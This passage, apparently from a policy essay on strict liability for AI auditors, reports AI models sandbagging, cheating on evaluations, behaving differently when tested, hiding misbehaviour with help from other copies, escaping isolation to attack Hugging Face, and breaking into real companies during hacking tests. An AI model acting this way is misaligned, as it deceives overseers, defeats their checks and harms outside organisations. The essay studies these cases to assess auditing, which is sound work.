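Some AI auditors seemed to do better than the humans. Claude Fable 5.1 fully identified 32% of the flaws without running any experiments, although the study was too small to establish that it was ahead. Humans and AI systems also noticed different flaws, so combining their reports helped. One researcher created all the sabotage and already knew the honest results, which a real saboteur might not. The figures therefore apply to auditors facing a capable and well-informed opponent, and honest mistakes might be easier or harder to find.

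### What black-box tests cannot show

An auditor with "black-box" access can send a model questions and read its answers but cannot see inside it. This makes it hard to tell why a model fails. For example, a model that cannot solve a chemistry problem may give the same wrong answer as one that pretends it cannot.

One of the sandbagging models in the UK exercise had learned to imitate a weaker model's mistakes, and Taylor and colleagues report that the auditors found nothing suspicious in its answers. Changing the instructions didn't help, because the honest models often improved as much as the sandbagging ones. One honest model was a copy of a small, familiar model, padded to look bigger, and the auditors found its behaviour suspicious because they expected it to perform better.

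Access to the models' internals gave the auditors better evidence, but they did not fully trust it. They searched for signs of deception with probes, simple programs that look for patterns in a model's internal activity. The probes correctly flagged the model that was sandbagging, or hiding its ability, by imitating a weaker model. But they also flagged harmless habits in other models, such as using double negatives, and the auditors could not reliably tell these from deception. Training the models was more useful. After training on a single correct answer, the imitator recovered its hidden ability, and the auditors identified it with confidence. The same training sometimes improved honest models too, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at proving it.

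Giving auditors more access to a model does not always improve the audit. In the AuditBench experiments, the AI investigator did best with tools that only needed the model's answers. Some tools for examining the model's internal activity helped on the easier models but made the investigator slightly worse on the harder ones, apparently because it followed false leads. By contrast, Anthropic found that tools for looking inside the model and searching its training data were key to finding the hidden objective in its own test. An auditor needs both access and a method that suits the fault, and usually has to choose the method before knowing what the fault is.

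### The four AI Assurance Levels

The AI Assurance Levels proposed by Brundage and colleagues describe how much an auditor can conclude from a given amount of access. Each level adds to the access and methods of the one below:

| Level | Time and access | What an audit can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of several versions of one system, with some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that are hard to draw out; differences between documents and actual practice; deliberate concealment |
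| AAL-2, moderate | Months; a partial view inside important systems, plus test records, past incidents and staff interviews | Careless safety work; selective reporting of favourable tests | Problems in systems the auditor did not sample; long-running concealment; secret training |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; a full view of all models and authority to examine any decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the auditor's monitoring |
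| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, unannounced inspections and checks on the computer hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Entirely new methods of evading checks |

An auditor at the first level might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At the second level, the auditor could also report that it had repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure. Brundage and colleagues expected the second level to become practical in early to mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in it. METR has staff-level access at Anthropic, which is part of what a second-level audit requires.

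Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that a first-level audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a second-level audit $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. The hypothetical audit of the purchasing agent, which costs $500,000 and takes four weeks, would be a typical first-level audit in price and length.

They also explain how an audit can correctly assess the system it examined and still miss the danger. The auditor may check a company's main product but not an internal tool with wider permissions. The company may later connect an approved model to a new tool or loosen its filters. A product may have excellent security while the underlying model sits on a poorly protected server, from which a thief could steal it and run it without safeguards. Components that are safe separately may also be unsafe together. The auditor of the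 purchasing agent missed this fault by testing one copy at a time.

The levels mostly measure how little an auditor has to rely on the company's word. They are a weaker measure of whether the auditor would discover a danger the company has also missed, because both could misunderstand the model even if the company is completely honest and the auditor sees everything. Brundage and colleagues list unknown weaknesses in the best available safety training among the uncertainties that remain even at AAL-3.

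### METR's three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's evaluation of an OpenAI model in June 2026 found real faults but failed to produce the measurement METR wanted. METR measures a model's ability to work alone by its "time horizon". A model with a time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test consisted of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

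METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic software. METR counted it as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test or used a forbidden method. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended on what METR did with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
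|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, and each way of counting the cheating attempts has a defect. Counting them as failures may understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to solve the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes treats finding a loophole as doing the work. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR regarded none of the three figures as a robust measurement, and said its tasks could not give reliable results anywhere near 270 hours.

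METR's time-horizon test had worked on less capable models. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. That range is wide, but all of it was compatible with METR's conclusion that the model was a low-risk improvement on its predecessors. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing ones and could not fully automate AI research. That may well be right, but METR based it mostly on other test scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress, rather than on its own test.

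The evaluation still uncovered a good deal. METR observed the cheating directly, and OpenAI shared internal incidents in which the model had concealed misbehaviour or tried to get round restrictions. METR found this somewhat reassuring, reasoning that if OpenAI's monitoring could catch these faults, it would probably also catch more alarming ones, such as systematic attempts to gain power. OpenAI had also avoided training the model on its written reasoning in a way that might have taught it to hide its intentions.

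METR added that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. It said an ordinary test before release cannot show whether a model misbehaves less or only hides it better, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. METR had agreed to confidentiality terms and OpenAI had reviewed its post, although METR said the review did not change its conclusions. It warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight that the public could rely on.

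### Models that behave differently in tests

An audit is useful only if the model behaves for the auditor much as it will for customers. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports on a study by researchers at Apollo Research and MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The researchers used 1,000 conversations and task records from 61 collections, and found that leading models were surprisingly good at recognising tests.

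When Apollo Research tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the model seldom deceived anyone. But Apollo said it could not rule out that the low rate was "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness" (Fortune, 2025), meaning the model's recognition that it was being tested. Apollo accurately counted what happened in its tests but could not say how far those results applied elsewhere.

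The user's identity can also affect a model's answers. In an August 2026 study with the AI safety laboratory Transluce, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues presented Claude models with 280 user identities, including well-known AI researchers, celebrities and ordinary people. When the user appeared to be a prominent AI figure, the models were on average about 1.4 percentage points less confident about their own future behaviour and graded answers slightly more harshly. Both effects were too consistent to be chance. A narrower comparison across 24 models from several developers found similar effects in most of them.

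The models rarely mentioned the user's identity in their written reasoning, and in several families the newest ones mentioned it least. An auditor that checks for this behaviour by reading the reasoning would usually find nothing. Zhong and colleagues did not consider the changes obviously harmful, but they worried that many safety tests use invented people and companies and might miss behaviour that occurs only with real ones. The AuditBench researchers had planted an extreme version of this fault by making models give only positive feedback to Anthropic's staff. The AI investigator rarely found the fault by chatting, but it succeeded in 29 of 32 attempts on two of the models when it had a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation.

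Even without any deception by the model, ordinary users can get different answers from those an auditor sees, because chatbots adapt to a person's earlier conversations and most tests start with a blank one. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) asked 800 users of ChatGPT and Gemini to put standard test questions to their own chatbots. Answers to the same question could differ markedly between a blank session and a user's account, and from one user's account to another. An auditor could reduce this problem by testing through real accounts, with the users' permission, but the sample would include only people who agreed to help.

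Deliberately searching for failures creates the opposite distortion. Anthropic cautions that when researchers adjust a scenario until a model fails, the failure rate is only a rough guide to how often the behaviour occurs. An auditor that reports such a failure needs separate evidence, preferably from actual use, to estimate how many customers are likely to encounter it.

### Time and people

Auditors can miss a fault even when they know how to find it. The second sandbagger in the UK exercise hid its ability on only one test, which required it to use software tools. Taylor and colleagues later found that training it on a single correct example would have raised its score on that test by 35 percentage points, which they believe would have been enough to persuade the auditors. The auditors had used this technique on the other sandbagger but ran out of time to adapt it to a test with tools.

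Adding auditors can help more than giving each one more time. In the exercise on sabotaged research, auditors got only slightly better, if at all, at telling sabotaged studies from the others between 30 and 90 minutes. Shenoy and colleagues then calculated how well several reports on the same study could identify its flaw, giving full marks for a correct diagnosis and half marks for a partial one. One auditor scored 21.9% on average, the best answers from two auditors scored 33.9%, and the best from all of a study's three to six auditors scored 47%. The calculation assumes that somebody could pick out the right diagnosis from the wrong ones, which was difficult even for the auditors who had made it, as they often gave their correct guesses a low probability.

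AI systems can read far more than people can, and auditors increasingly depend on them, as the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in did. Anthropic developed its auditing agents partly because human audits take up much of its researchers' time and the number of models keeps growing. However, the audit of the saboteurs succeeded because a person read the original conversations rather than relying on the automated summary.

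### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, some AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised shared board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents apparently attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored, and less to steal the answers.

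A careful auditor could have foreseen some of this. On 26 June, about two weeks before the attack, METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had exploited faults in METR's tests and looked for hidden information about the expected answers. Anyone planning to test a similar model's hacking skills therefore had good reason to expect it to investigate the scoring. The auditor could also have checked whether agents in the test could reach each other or real companies' systems. These are ordinary computer security checks that don't require predicting what the agents will do.

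Cooperation between agents was harder to foresee, although the incidents OpenAI shared with METR included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. An auditor could reasonably have asked what would happen if many copies could communicate, but would have had little basis for predicting that hundreds would join an attack on an outside company. METR's June figures came from scoring attempts at separate coding tasks, which does not measure what agents do as a group. The cooperation belongs with the emergent hazards, which arise only when systems interact.

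Hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were. METR knew about the cheating, the concealment and the messages between copies, and it still found OpenAI's ability to detect them reassuring. An auditor could reasonably have drawn the same conclusion in June, but would have had a much weaker excuse for failing to check whether the agents were really isolated.

An auditor could now run a large group of agents in a sealed environment and look for unauthorised communication, which would make a repeat of the Hugging Face attack easier to catch. The test would not yet be validated, because nobody has established how many agents it needs, how long it should last or whether agents behave the same way when they recognise the environment as artificial. The results could also be hard to interpret. The investigators had trouble interpreting their records even though they knew an attack had taken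 place, and an auditor would have to decide which messages mattered in a similar volume before any attack.

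## Whether undetectable risks defeat the case for strict liability

The Future Society needed only one sentence to object that auditors cannot audit for novel risks. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. Auditors cannot reliably find hazards of a kind nobody has met before.
2. If an auditor cannot find a hazard, the threat of damages cannot lead it to prevent the harm.
3. Liability that prevents no harm only raises audit fees or drives auditors out of business.
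4. Auditors should therefore not be strictly liable for harm from such hazards.

The claim about detection is largely right, but it applies to fewer cases than it seems to. De Havilland missed the weakness in the Comet's cabin although a better test was possible. An auditor that misses a hazard because it chose a poor method or skipped a standard test cannot use novelty as an excuse. The flaw in the paired purchasing agents is a borderline case, because a test with two copies would have cost little but no auditor had thought of running one. The objection is most convincing for hazards that no method available at the time was likely to find.

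### A hazard that extra work barely helps to find

In the earlier example, a system had a 2% chance of containing a hazard that would cause $500 million of harm, and another $2 million of work greatly improved the auditor's chance of finding it. Suppose instead that nobody knows how to look for the hazard, so the same $2 million raises the chance of finding it only from zero to 1%.

| | Familiar hazard | Unprecedented hazard |
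|---|---|---|
| Chance of detection without the extra work | 60% | 0% |
| Chance of detection with the extra work | 90% | 1% |
| Expected damages without the extra work | $4 million | $10 million |
| Expected damages with the extra work | $1 million | $9.9 million |
| Saving from $2 million of extra work | $3 million | $0.1 million |

The auditor will not do the extra work on the unprecedented hazard, and society has no reason to want it to, because the work would cost $2 million and prevent only $0.1 million in expected harm. It would be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of detection by more than 20 percentage points. The auditor still expects to pay about $10 million in damages, so strict liability is most expensive for it when the hazard is one that extra searching is least likely to find.

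Real auditors would not even know the 2% figure. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* argues that liability alone gives companies only a weak incentive to guard against catastrophes, because managers tend to ignore such extreme costs. It also argues that nobody has good quantitative models of catastrophic AI risk. An auditor might likewise ignore a liability it cannot calculate, especially if the damages would bankrupt it many times over.

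The objection is right that liability will not make auditors search much harder for undetectable risks. But an auditor can also prevent harm by developing better tests or withholding its approval.

### Paying for better tests

The table covers a single audit, but an auditor can use a new test many times. Suppose $20 million of research produces a test that finds the unprecedented hazard half the time. The test would cut expected damages by $5 million in each later audit, so the research would pay for itself after four.

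The New Jersey Supreme Court used similar reasoning in *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982). Companies that had sold asbestos products argued that nobody could have known of the danger at the time. The court rejected this defence to failure-to-warn claims, partly because making companies pay for undiscovered hazards would encourage them to invest in safety research. Two years later, in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories*, a case about an antibiotic that discoloured a child's teeth, the court limited *Beshada* to the circumstances of that case and held that a manufacturer could avoid liability by proving that the relevant knowledge had not been available.

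Auditors are in a worse position than manufacturers to pay for such research. An auditor with only $50 million in assets would save $0.5 million per audit and need 40 audits to recover the cost. It would also have to pay before knowing whether the research would work. If its competitors then copied the test, they would lower their fees, and clients would get most of the benefit. The auditor could keep the test secret, but the systems its competitors audited would stay more dangerous than necessary.

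A large developer has more money than an auditor, unlimited access to its own model, and the staff to experiment on it. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) argues that strict liability would give developers an especially clear reason to invest in safety beyond what regulations require. A developer liable for the full $500 million could pay for the research and give the test to its auditors. Auditor liability adds most when the same hazard is likely to appear in many developers' systems and no single developer would recover the cost of studying it.

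### Refusing or qualifying approval

An auditor can keep a hazard off the market without finding it if it notices that its tests do not cover how people will use the system. The auditor of the purchasing agent tested one copy at a time, so it could have limited its approval to agents that deal only with people.

Strict liability gives auditors a reason to set such limits. If full approval of a system adds $10 million to an auditor's expected damages, the auditor will ask for at least that much more in fees or refuse to give it. A developer that expects to earn $50 million from the release can afford the higher fee, but one that expects $5 million cannot, and its system stays off the market. Keeping that system off the market is the right result if the developer's earnings are a fair measure of its value to society, because the expected harm is then twice the benefit.

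This calculation again depends on the auditor having some idea of the danger. Without that, it might reject every unfamiliar system, including harmless ones. It would have reason to be too cautious, because it would pay for the damage a bad system does but receive little of the value a good one creates. Refusing approval prevents harm only if the developer needs that approval to release the system. Illinois requires an audit but lets a developer release a model after an unfavourable report.

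Qualified approvals create another problem. If a sentence such as "we did not test agents in pairs" protects the auditor from liability, the auditor will want one for everything it did not test, and its approval will cover very little. Without that protection, the auditor has less reason to include the sentence. A regulator could instead make the limit binding on the developer, so that nobody could sell the agent for dealing with other agents until an auditor had tested that use. The qualification would then prevent harm as well as shift its cost.

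### Higher fees and compensation

Higher fees can keep dangerous systems off the market, so they are not necessarily wasteful. Langenbucher attributes this theory to the law professor Assaf Hamdani. It works poorly if auditors cannot tell which clients are dangerous. Suppose ten developers each ask for approval of a system. Five of the systems each have a 4% chance of causing $500 million of harm, and the other five are harmless. The auditor cannot tell them apart, so it adds the average expected damages, $10 million, to every fee. A developer with a harmless system worth $8 million drops out. If all five harmless systems disappear, the auditor has to add $20 million to each remaining fee. Hamdani thought that strict liability could drive out honest clients while wrongdoers stayed, make the whole market collapse, or change very little.

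Auditors could still base their fees on rough signs of danger, such as whether an agent can spend money or act without a human's approval. Car insurers similarly charge young drivers more without knowing which of them will crash. Such fees would discourage risky kinds of system, but they would reveal little about a hidden flaw in a particular one.

The compensation argument for strict liability does not depend on whether audits can detect the risk. A passer-by injured by an AI system suffers the same harm whether or not anyone foresaw the accident, and it seems unfair that she should bear the loss while the companies that profited from the system pay nothing. Under ordinary American tort law she might recover nothing from anyone, because courts usually refuse damages for unforeseeable injuries, as van der Merwe and colleagues note.

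That is a good reason to make someone pay without proof of fault, but the developer is usually a better choice than the auditor. It earns most of the profit, decides when to release the system and can change or withdraw it at the first signs of trouble. It is also usually richer. The auditor's money is most useful to victims when the developer is bankrupt or beyond the reach of the courts, as it was for many of the women with PIP implants. For losses larger than either company could pay, Hyperdimensional suggests collective insurance of the kind the US government supports for nuclear power.

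### Langenbucher's objections

Novelty is only part of Langenbucher's case against strict liability. She argues that all the standard objections to strict liability for financial gatekeepers apply more strongly to AI.

The standards for AI audits are unsettled. Accountants largely agree on what "materiality" and "going concern" mean, but researchers, lawyers and policymakers still dispute "fairness" and "explainability". New York City, for instance, requires a bias audit of automated hiring tools, in which the auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the group selected most often. Langenbucher points out that this ratio captures some forms of discrimination and misses others. The city requires it for sex, race and ethnicity but not age, so a tool could pass and still reject most applicants over 60. Langenbucher argues that such rules make lawsuits unpredictable and insurance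 expensive. AI auditors also have to make more forecasts than accountants, so more of their conclusions may later look wrong. She expects nervous auditors to monitor too much and advise clients to do more than the law requires.

Strict liability does not solve this problem, because the court would still have to decide whether a hiring tool was unfair before making anyone pay. The objection is much weaker when an AI system injures someone or steals money, because nobody needs a theory of fairness to recognise the harm.

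She also thinks the expectation gap will be wider in AI than in accounting. Customers who know little about a system may read any certificate as approval of the whole product, even if the auditor examined only bias, robustness or documentation. An auditor liable for every later harm would have to pay for harms caused by things nobody had asked it to examine. A legislature could limit an auditor's liability to what its report claims, but auditors might then certify narrower claims.

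Even with that limit, the auditor of the purchasing agent would have to pay. It reported that the evidence supported the claim that the agent never sent money without a human's approval, and the agent then sent money without approval. The wholesaler had understood the audit's scope, and although the agent failed in a new way, the audit was supposed to rule out that failure. Limiting liability to the stated claim therefore protects auditors when readers expect an audit to cover more than it does, but not when a novel hazard makes the claim false.

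Langenbucher's remaining two objections are that auditors usually have limited access to the model and its data, and that they are therefore not the cheapest cost avoider. The developer of the purchasing agent could have made it accept only approvals with a code that another agent could not produce. The auditor could at most have recommended this, and only if it had known how the agent recognised approvals.

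More access weakens the objection. METR's staff at Anthropic can see far more than a tester who exchanges messages with a model, though they still cannot redesign it. An auditor may even be the cheapest cost avoider if it works for several developers, because it may discover a failure at one that is still novel to the others. But its confidentiality agreements may prevent it from warning them.

### The development-risk defence

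A legislature that accepted the objection could still make auditors strictly liable for everything except undiscoverable hazards. EU law already has such an exception for manufacturers. The revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers pay for damage caused by defective products even if they were careful. Under the development-risk defence in Article 11, a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The relevant time includes any period after the sale when the manufacturer still controls the product, which may be years for software that it keeps updating.

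Not every EU country has to offer the defence. Finland and Luxembourg excluded it under the 1985 directive, and the new directive lets countries keep such exclusions or, under certain conditions, introduce them for particular types of product.

The directive applies neither its strict liability nor its development-risk defence to auditors. If a legislature copied both for AI auditors, the result would be stricter than negligence. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), the EU's Court of Justice held that the defence depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, whatever the normal practice in the industry. The auditor of the purchasing agent would escape liability for negligence because no competitor tested agents in pairs, but it could lose the defence if one researcher had already published a paper showing that agents mistake each other's messages for human ones.

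The defence also distinguishes risks nobody knew about from known risks nobody could test for. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients in England sued after catching hepatitis C from blood transfusions. The blood services had known that some donated blood was infected, but at first could not tell which bags. The judge refused the defence because the risk itself was known. Two years earlier, an Amsterdam court had accepted the defence in a case of HIV from a transfusion, because no test could have detected the donor's very recent infection. An AI model that behaves well only during tests is also a known hazard without a valid test, so an auditor would probably be liable under the English approach but not under the Dutch one.

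Cost is an even harder problem, because someone with enough money could eventually have found almost any flaw. In an earlier example, the cost of one such search was put at $3 billion. If a hazard counts as discoverable whenever some enormous search would have revealed it, the defence protects almost nobody. If it counts only when the search would have been affordable, the court has to compare the cost of the search with the harm it could have prevented, as in the Learned Hand formula for negligence. The defence would then bring back the inquiry into care that strict liability was supposed to avoid, although the auditor would now bear the burden of proof.

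In *Beshada*, the New Jersey court rejected the asbestos companies' defence partly because trials about what science could have discovered would be costly and confusing. American law on defective designs later moved away from strict liability. Hyperdimensional describes how the *Third Restatement of Torts* (1998), an influential guide for judges, replaced it with a comparison of risks and benefits that is closer to negligence.

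### Judging a novel hazard in hindsight

After an accident, people tend to overestimate how predictable it was, a tendency psychologists call hindsight bias. In 1995, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested its effect on legal judgments by asking volunteers about a city's precautions against a flood. Three-quarters of those who judged in advance thought a flood too unlikely to justify more precautions. A majority of those who learned that the flood had happened thought the city had been negligent not to take them. An attempt to counteract the bias made no significant difference.

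In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, Monroy expects jurors to react to AI in a similar way, treating its unexpected behaviour as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards. This is a litigation consultant's opinion, not a finding about actual jurors, but it fits the flood experiment. Jurors who have heard how two purchasing agents approved each other's payments will find it obvious that the agents should have been tested in pairs.

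An exception for novel hazards might therefore protect auditors less than its wording suggests. A cautious auditor would have to set its fees almost as if the exception did not exist. Judges can also err in auditors' favor. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe foreseeability as a pliable concept that courts sometimes use to reject claims because liability would seem unfair. Strict liability without the exception is harsher on auditors but less prone to both errors, because courts do not have to decide what anyone should have foreseen.

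### When the test itself causes the harm

Auditors look for dangers that others have created, but their tests can also create new ones. In 2026, several AI models broke into the computer systems of real companies during tests run by Irregular, a security firm that measures models' hacking ability before release. The developers had switched off some of the models' safeguards for these tests.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a test in which models had to help a malicious employee steal data from an invented company. The company's name happened to match a real internet domain, and the test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. Most models stayed inside the simulation, but a few attacked the real domain.

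Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the most detailed account. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models had broken into a total of three organisations:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company with the matching name and reached a database containing several hundred rows of its data. The model eventually recognised that the company was real and continued anyway.
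- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library. The package was available for about an hour, ran on 15 real systems and gave the model login details belonging to a security company.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realised that the target was real.

Models from other developers did similar things. OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had exploited a website whose name matched the invented target. Calcalist reported that Meta had traced a breach by its Muse Spark 1.1 model to the same misconfiguration. In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May and had guessed a password in one case, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*.

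The companies' accounts of who was responsible differ. Anthropic first blamed a "misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner", and acknowledged that both companies could have checked the internet connections or monitored the tests better. It promised to approach the fixes as if the responsibility were its own. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to a misconfiguration inside a third party's test environment. OpenAI also described a misconfigured environment. Irregular accepts that it unintentionally left internet access on and overlooked the real domain, but it wants clearer agreements with clients about each test's setup, to prevent "future misunderstandings".

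The accounts also differ on how many faults there were. Irregular traces all the public disclosures to one issue in a single test scenario, while Anthropic describes a different scenario for each of its three incidents. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) treats the affair as largely one supplier's problem and leaves out the developers' part in it. Anthropic told its models they had no internet access and did not limit where they could look. It thinks clearer instructions might have prevented the attacks.

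Whoever was responsible, the objection about undetectable hazards is weak here. Nobody had to predict what the models would do, because a model without internet access cannot attack a company over the internet. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security expert quoted in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), described ensuring that models are offline as a matter of "basic control measures". Irregular later cut off internet access for all the models it tests, according to Semafor's source. Checking a connection costs far less than the $2 million search in the deterrence model and removes nearly all of this danger.

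For the same reason, the victims of an accidental connection might not need strict liability, since they could argue that a careful tester would have checked. Strict liability would matter more when a tester takes reasonable precautions or deliberately runs the risk. In a July test, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access so they would work more like real attackers. It told them which simulated networks to attack, but not how they could use the open internet. OpenAI reported that the institute found 19 incidents in which models went beyond the test's limits, two of them involving an OpenAI model. Private testers face the same choice, and Irregular argues that internet access is sometimes essential for a realistic test. Under strict liability, a private tester that chose the more realistic test would pay for any harm to outsiders, and no court would have to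 decide whether the extra realism had been worth the risk.

American judges could in principle impose strict liability for such tests without a new statute, by treating them like the storage of explosives. Van der Merwe and colleagues list what courts consider when deciding whether an activity is abnormally dangerous, including the size of the risk, how far reasonable care can reduce it and how common the activity is. The last factor favors strict liability, because few firms test AI models for hacking ability with the safeguards removed. But a tester could argue that simple precautions make the work safe enough for a negligence rule, and courts seldom add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities.

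A tester's control has limits too. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped an isolated environment through a previously unknown software flaw. A tester in that position could fairly call the flaw novel, but the tester would still have chosen to run a dangerous test near other people's systems. Matt Fredrikson, whose company Gray Swan also tests AI models, told Semafor that testers probably need new best practices.

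Many victims may never learn that they have a claim. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations its models had entered, and neither had noticed. Irregular found the breaches hard to spot because they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, among records full of simulated attacks. Anthropic later discovered a fourth incident, from January 2026, in records that its first search had missed. Victims who sue will have to prove what happened, and the tester and developer may then dispute how to divide the damages. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* points out that the developer often has no control over the tester's equipment, and recommends contracts that cover it. Such a contract could settle how the two companies share the damages, but it would not bind the company whose systems the model had entered.

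## How liability would change what auditors do

New York City already requires AI audits in which the auditor risks very little. Under Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, an employer may not use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The city can fine an employer up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, but the law has no penalty for a careless auditor. It also doesn't set a level of bias at which the employer must stop using the tool.

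In 2024 Lucas Wright and colleagues searched the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports. The law covers only tools that largely guide or replace human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do, so an outsider can't tell which of the employers without a posted report broke the law. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city had found one apparent violation among 32 companies, while his staff found at least 17.

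An auditor in this market has little reason to go beyond the ratios the law prescribes. If rejected applicants could sue the auditor, it would have to decide whether to check the employer's data, test for age discrimination, charge more or turn the work down. New York's experience is a baseline for a system in which almost nobody faces consequences for a poor audit. It does not isolate the effect of exempting auditors from liability, because New York has also done little to enforce the law against employers.

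### More testing and more warnings

Liability should lead an auditor to run any test that costs less than the damages it saves. Venkataraman, Weber and Willenborg found signs of this in a 2008 study of American companies going public. Section 11 requires the auditor of such a company to prove its own diligence, while a more lenient law covers the company's later annual accounts. The accounts covered by Section 11 were more cautious about profits, and auditors charged more to audit them. Companies change in other ways after they go public, but this comparison is about as close as accounting comes to a test of strict liability.

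Most of the other evidence concerns warnings. An accountant who doubts that a client will survive the coming year adds a "going-concern" warning to the audit report. *State Liability Regimes within the United States and Auditor Reporting* (Anantharaman, Pittman and Wans, 2013) compared American states by how easily outsiders could sue an auditor for negligence and by how courts divided damages among several defendants. Financially distressed companies were more likely to receive a warning if they came from high-liability states.

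Companies in those states might have been weaker, so the researchers looked at two changes that sharply reduced auditors' liability, in California in 1992, the year of *Bily*, and in New Jersey in 1995. They compared how the frequency of warnings changed in each state with how it changed elsewhere, which removes the effect of nationwide events such as a recession. Warnings became significantly less common in California and New Jersey.

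More warnings are useful only if they go to the right companies. In 1991 a court ruling expanded the duties that directors of nearly insolvent Delaware companies owed to creditors. *Third-Party Consequences of Changes in Managerial Fiduciary Duties* reports that auditors then issued more going-concern warnings to such companies, and that more of the warnings were false alarms. The ruling didn't change auditors' liability, so this is indirect evidence that legal pressure makes auditors overcautious. A false alarm can frighten a company's lenders and so cause the failure it predicts. An unnecessary warning about a medical AI system could keep it out of hospitals that would have benefited from it.

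Fargher and Jiang, in *Changes in the audit environment and auditors' propensity to issue going-concern opinions*, found that auditors also became more conservative after the corporate collapses of 2000 to 2002, including Enron's. Lawsuits, insurance costs, press attention and official scrutiny all increased at the same time, so nobody can tell how much of the change was due to liability.

A warning can also protect the auditor that issues it. *Modifying Exposure* examined companies that the Securities and Exchange Commission had accused of fraudulent accounting and found that a going-concern warning made enforcement action against the auditor less likely. An auditor that had warned of bankruptcy could benefit even if it had missed the fraud.

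Reducing liability does not always make audits worse. Clive Lennox and Bing Li studied British accounting firms that became limited liability partnerships, a legal form that protects partners' personal assets from claims over their colleagues' mistakes. They found no evidence that audit quality fell. But clients could still sue the firms, and the firms still had regulators and reputations to worry about.

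These studies support the prediction that more liability would make AI auditors more cautious, but they are weaker evidence that it would lead them to find more hazards. Most of the studies compare versions of negligence, so they involve smaller legal changes than a move to strict liability. Researchers also have thousands of going-concern warnings, each of which they can check within about a year by seeing whether the company failed, while nobody has a comparable record for AI audits.

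AI auditors also do different work from accountants. Langenbucher points out that accountants and their clients both know the accounting rules well, whereas an AI auditor first has to build a common understanding between programmers and lawyers. An accountant under pressure can also do more of a familiar procedure, such as confirming balances with a bank. When nobody has developed a test for a hazard, an AI auditor has no such procedure to expand, so it is more likely to show extra caution through warnings and refusals.

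### Higher fees and adverse selection

Auditors that expect to pay more in damages charge more. In 2002 Seetharaman, Gul and Lynn reported that British auditors charged higher fees to clients whose shares traded in the United States, where auditors face more lawsuits. They found no such increase for clients with shares in other foreign markets.

A higher fee does little harm if it reflects the client's own risk. *Gatekeeper Liability* (Hamdani, 2003) examines what happens when clients differ in ways the gatekeeper cannot see. A fee based on average risk can drive out safe clients, as in the earlier example of ten developers, and each departure raises the fee for those who remain. Economists call this adverse selection.

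Suppose four developers each want approval for a system, and the audits themselves cost nothing. The auditor cannot tell the systems apart, so it adds the average expected harm to every fee.

| System | Expected harm | Value to its developer | Fee when the developer decides | Developer's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | $8 million | $10 million | Leaves first |
| B | $5 million | $12 million | $13.3 million | Leaves second |
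| C | $10 million | $16 million | $17.5 million | Leaves third |
| D | $25 million | $30 million | $25 million | Stays |

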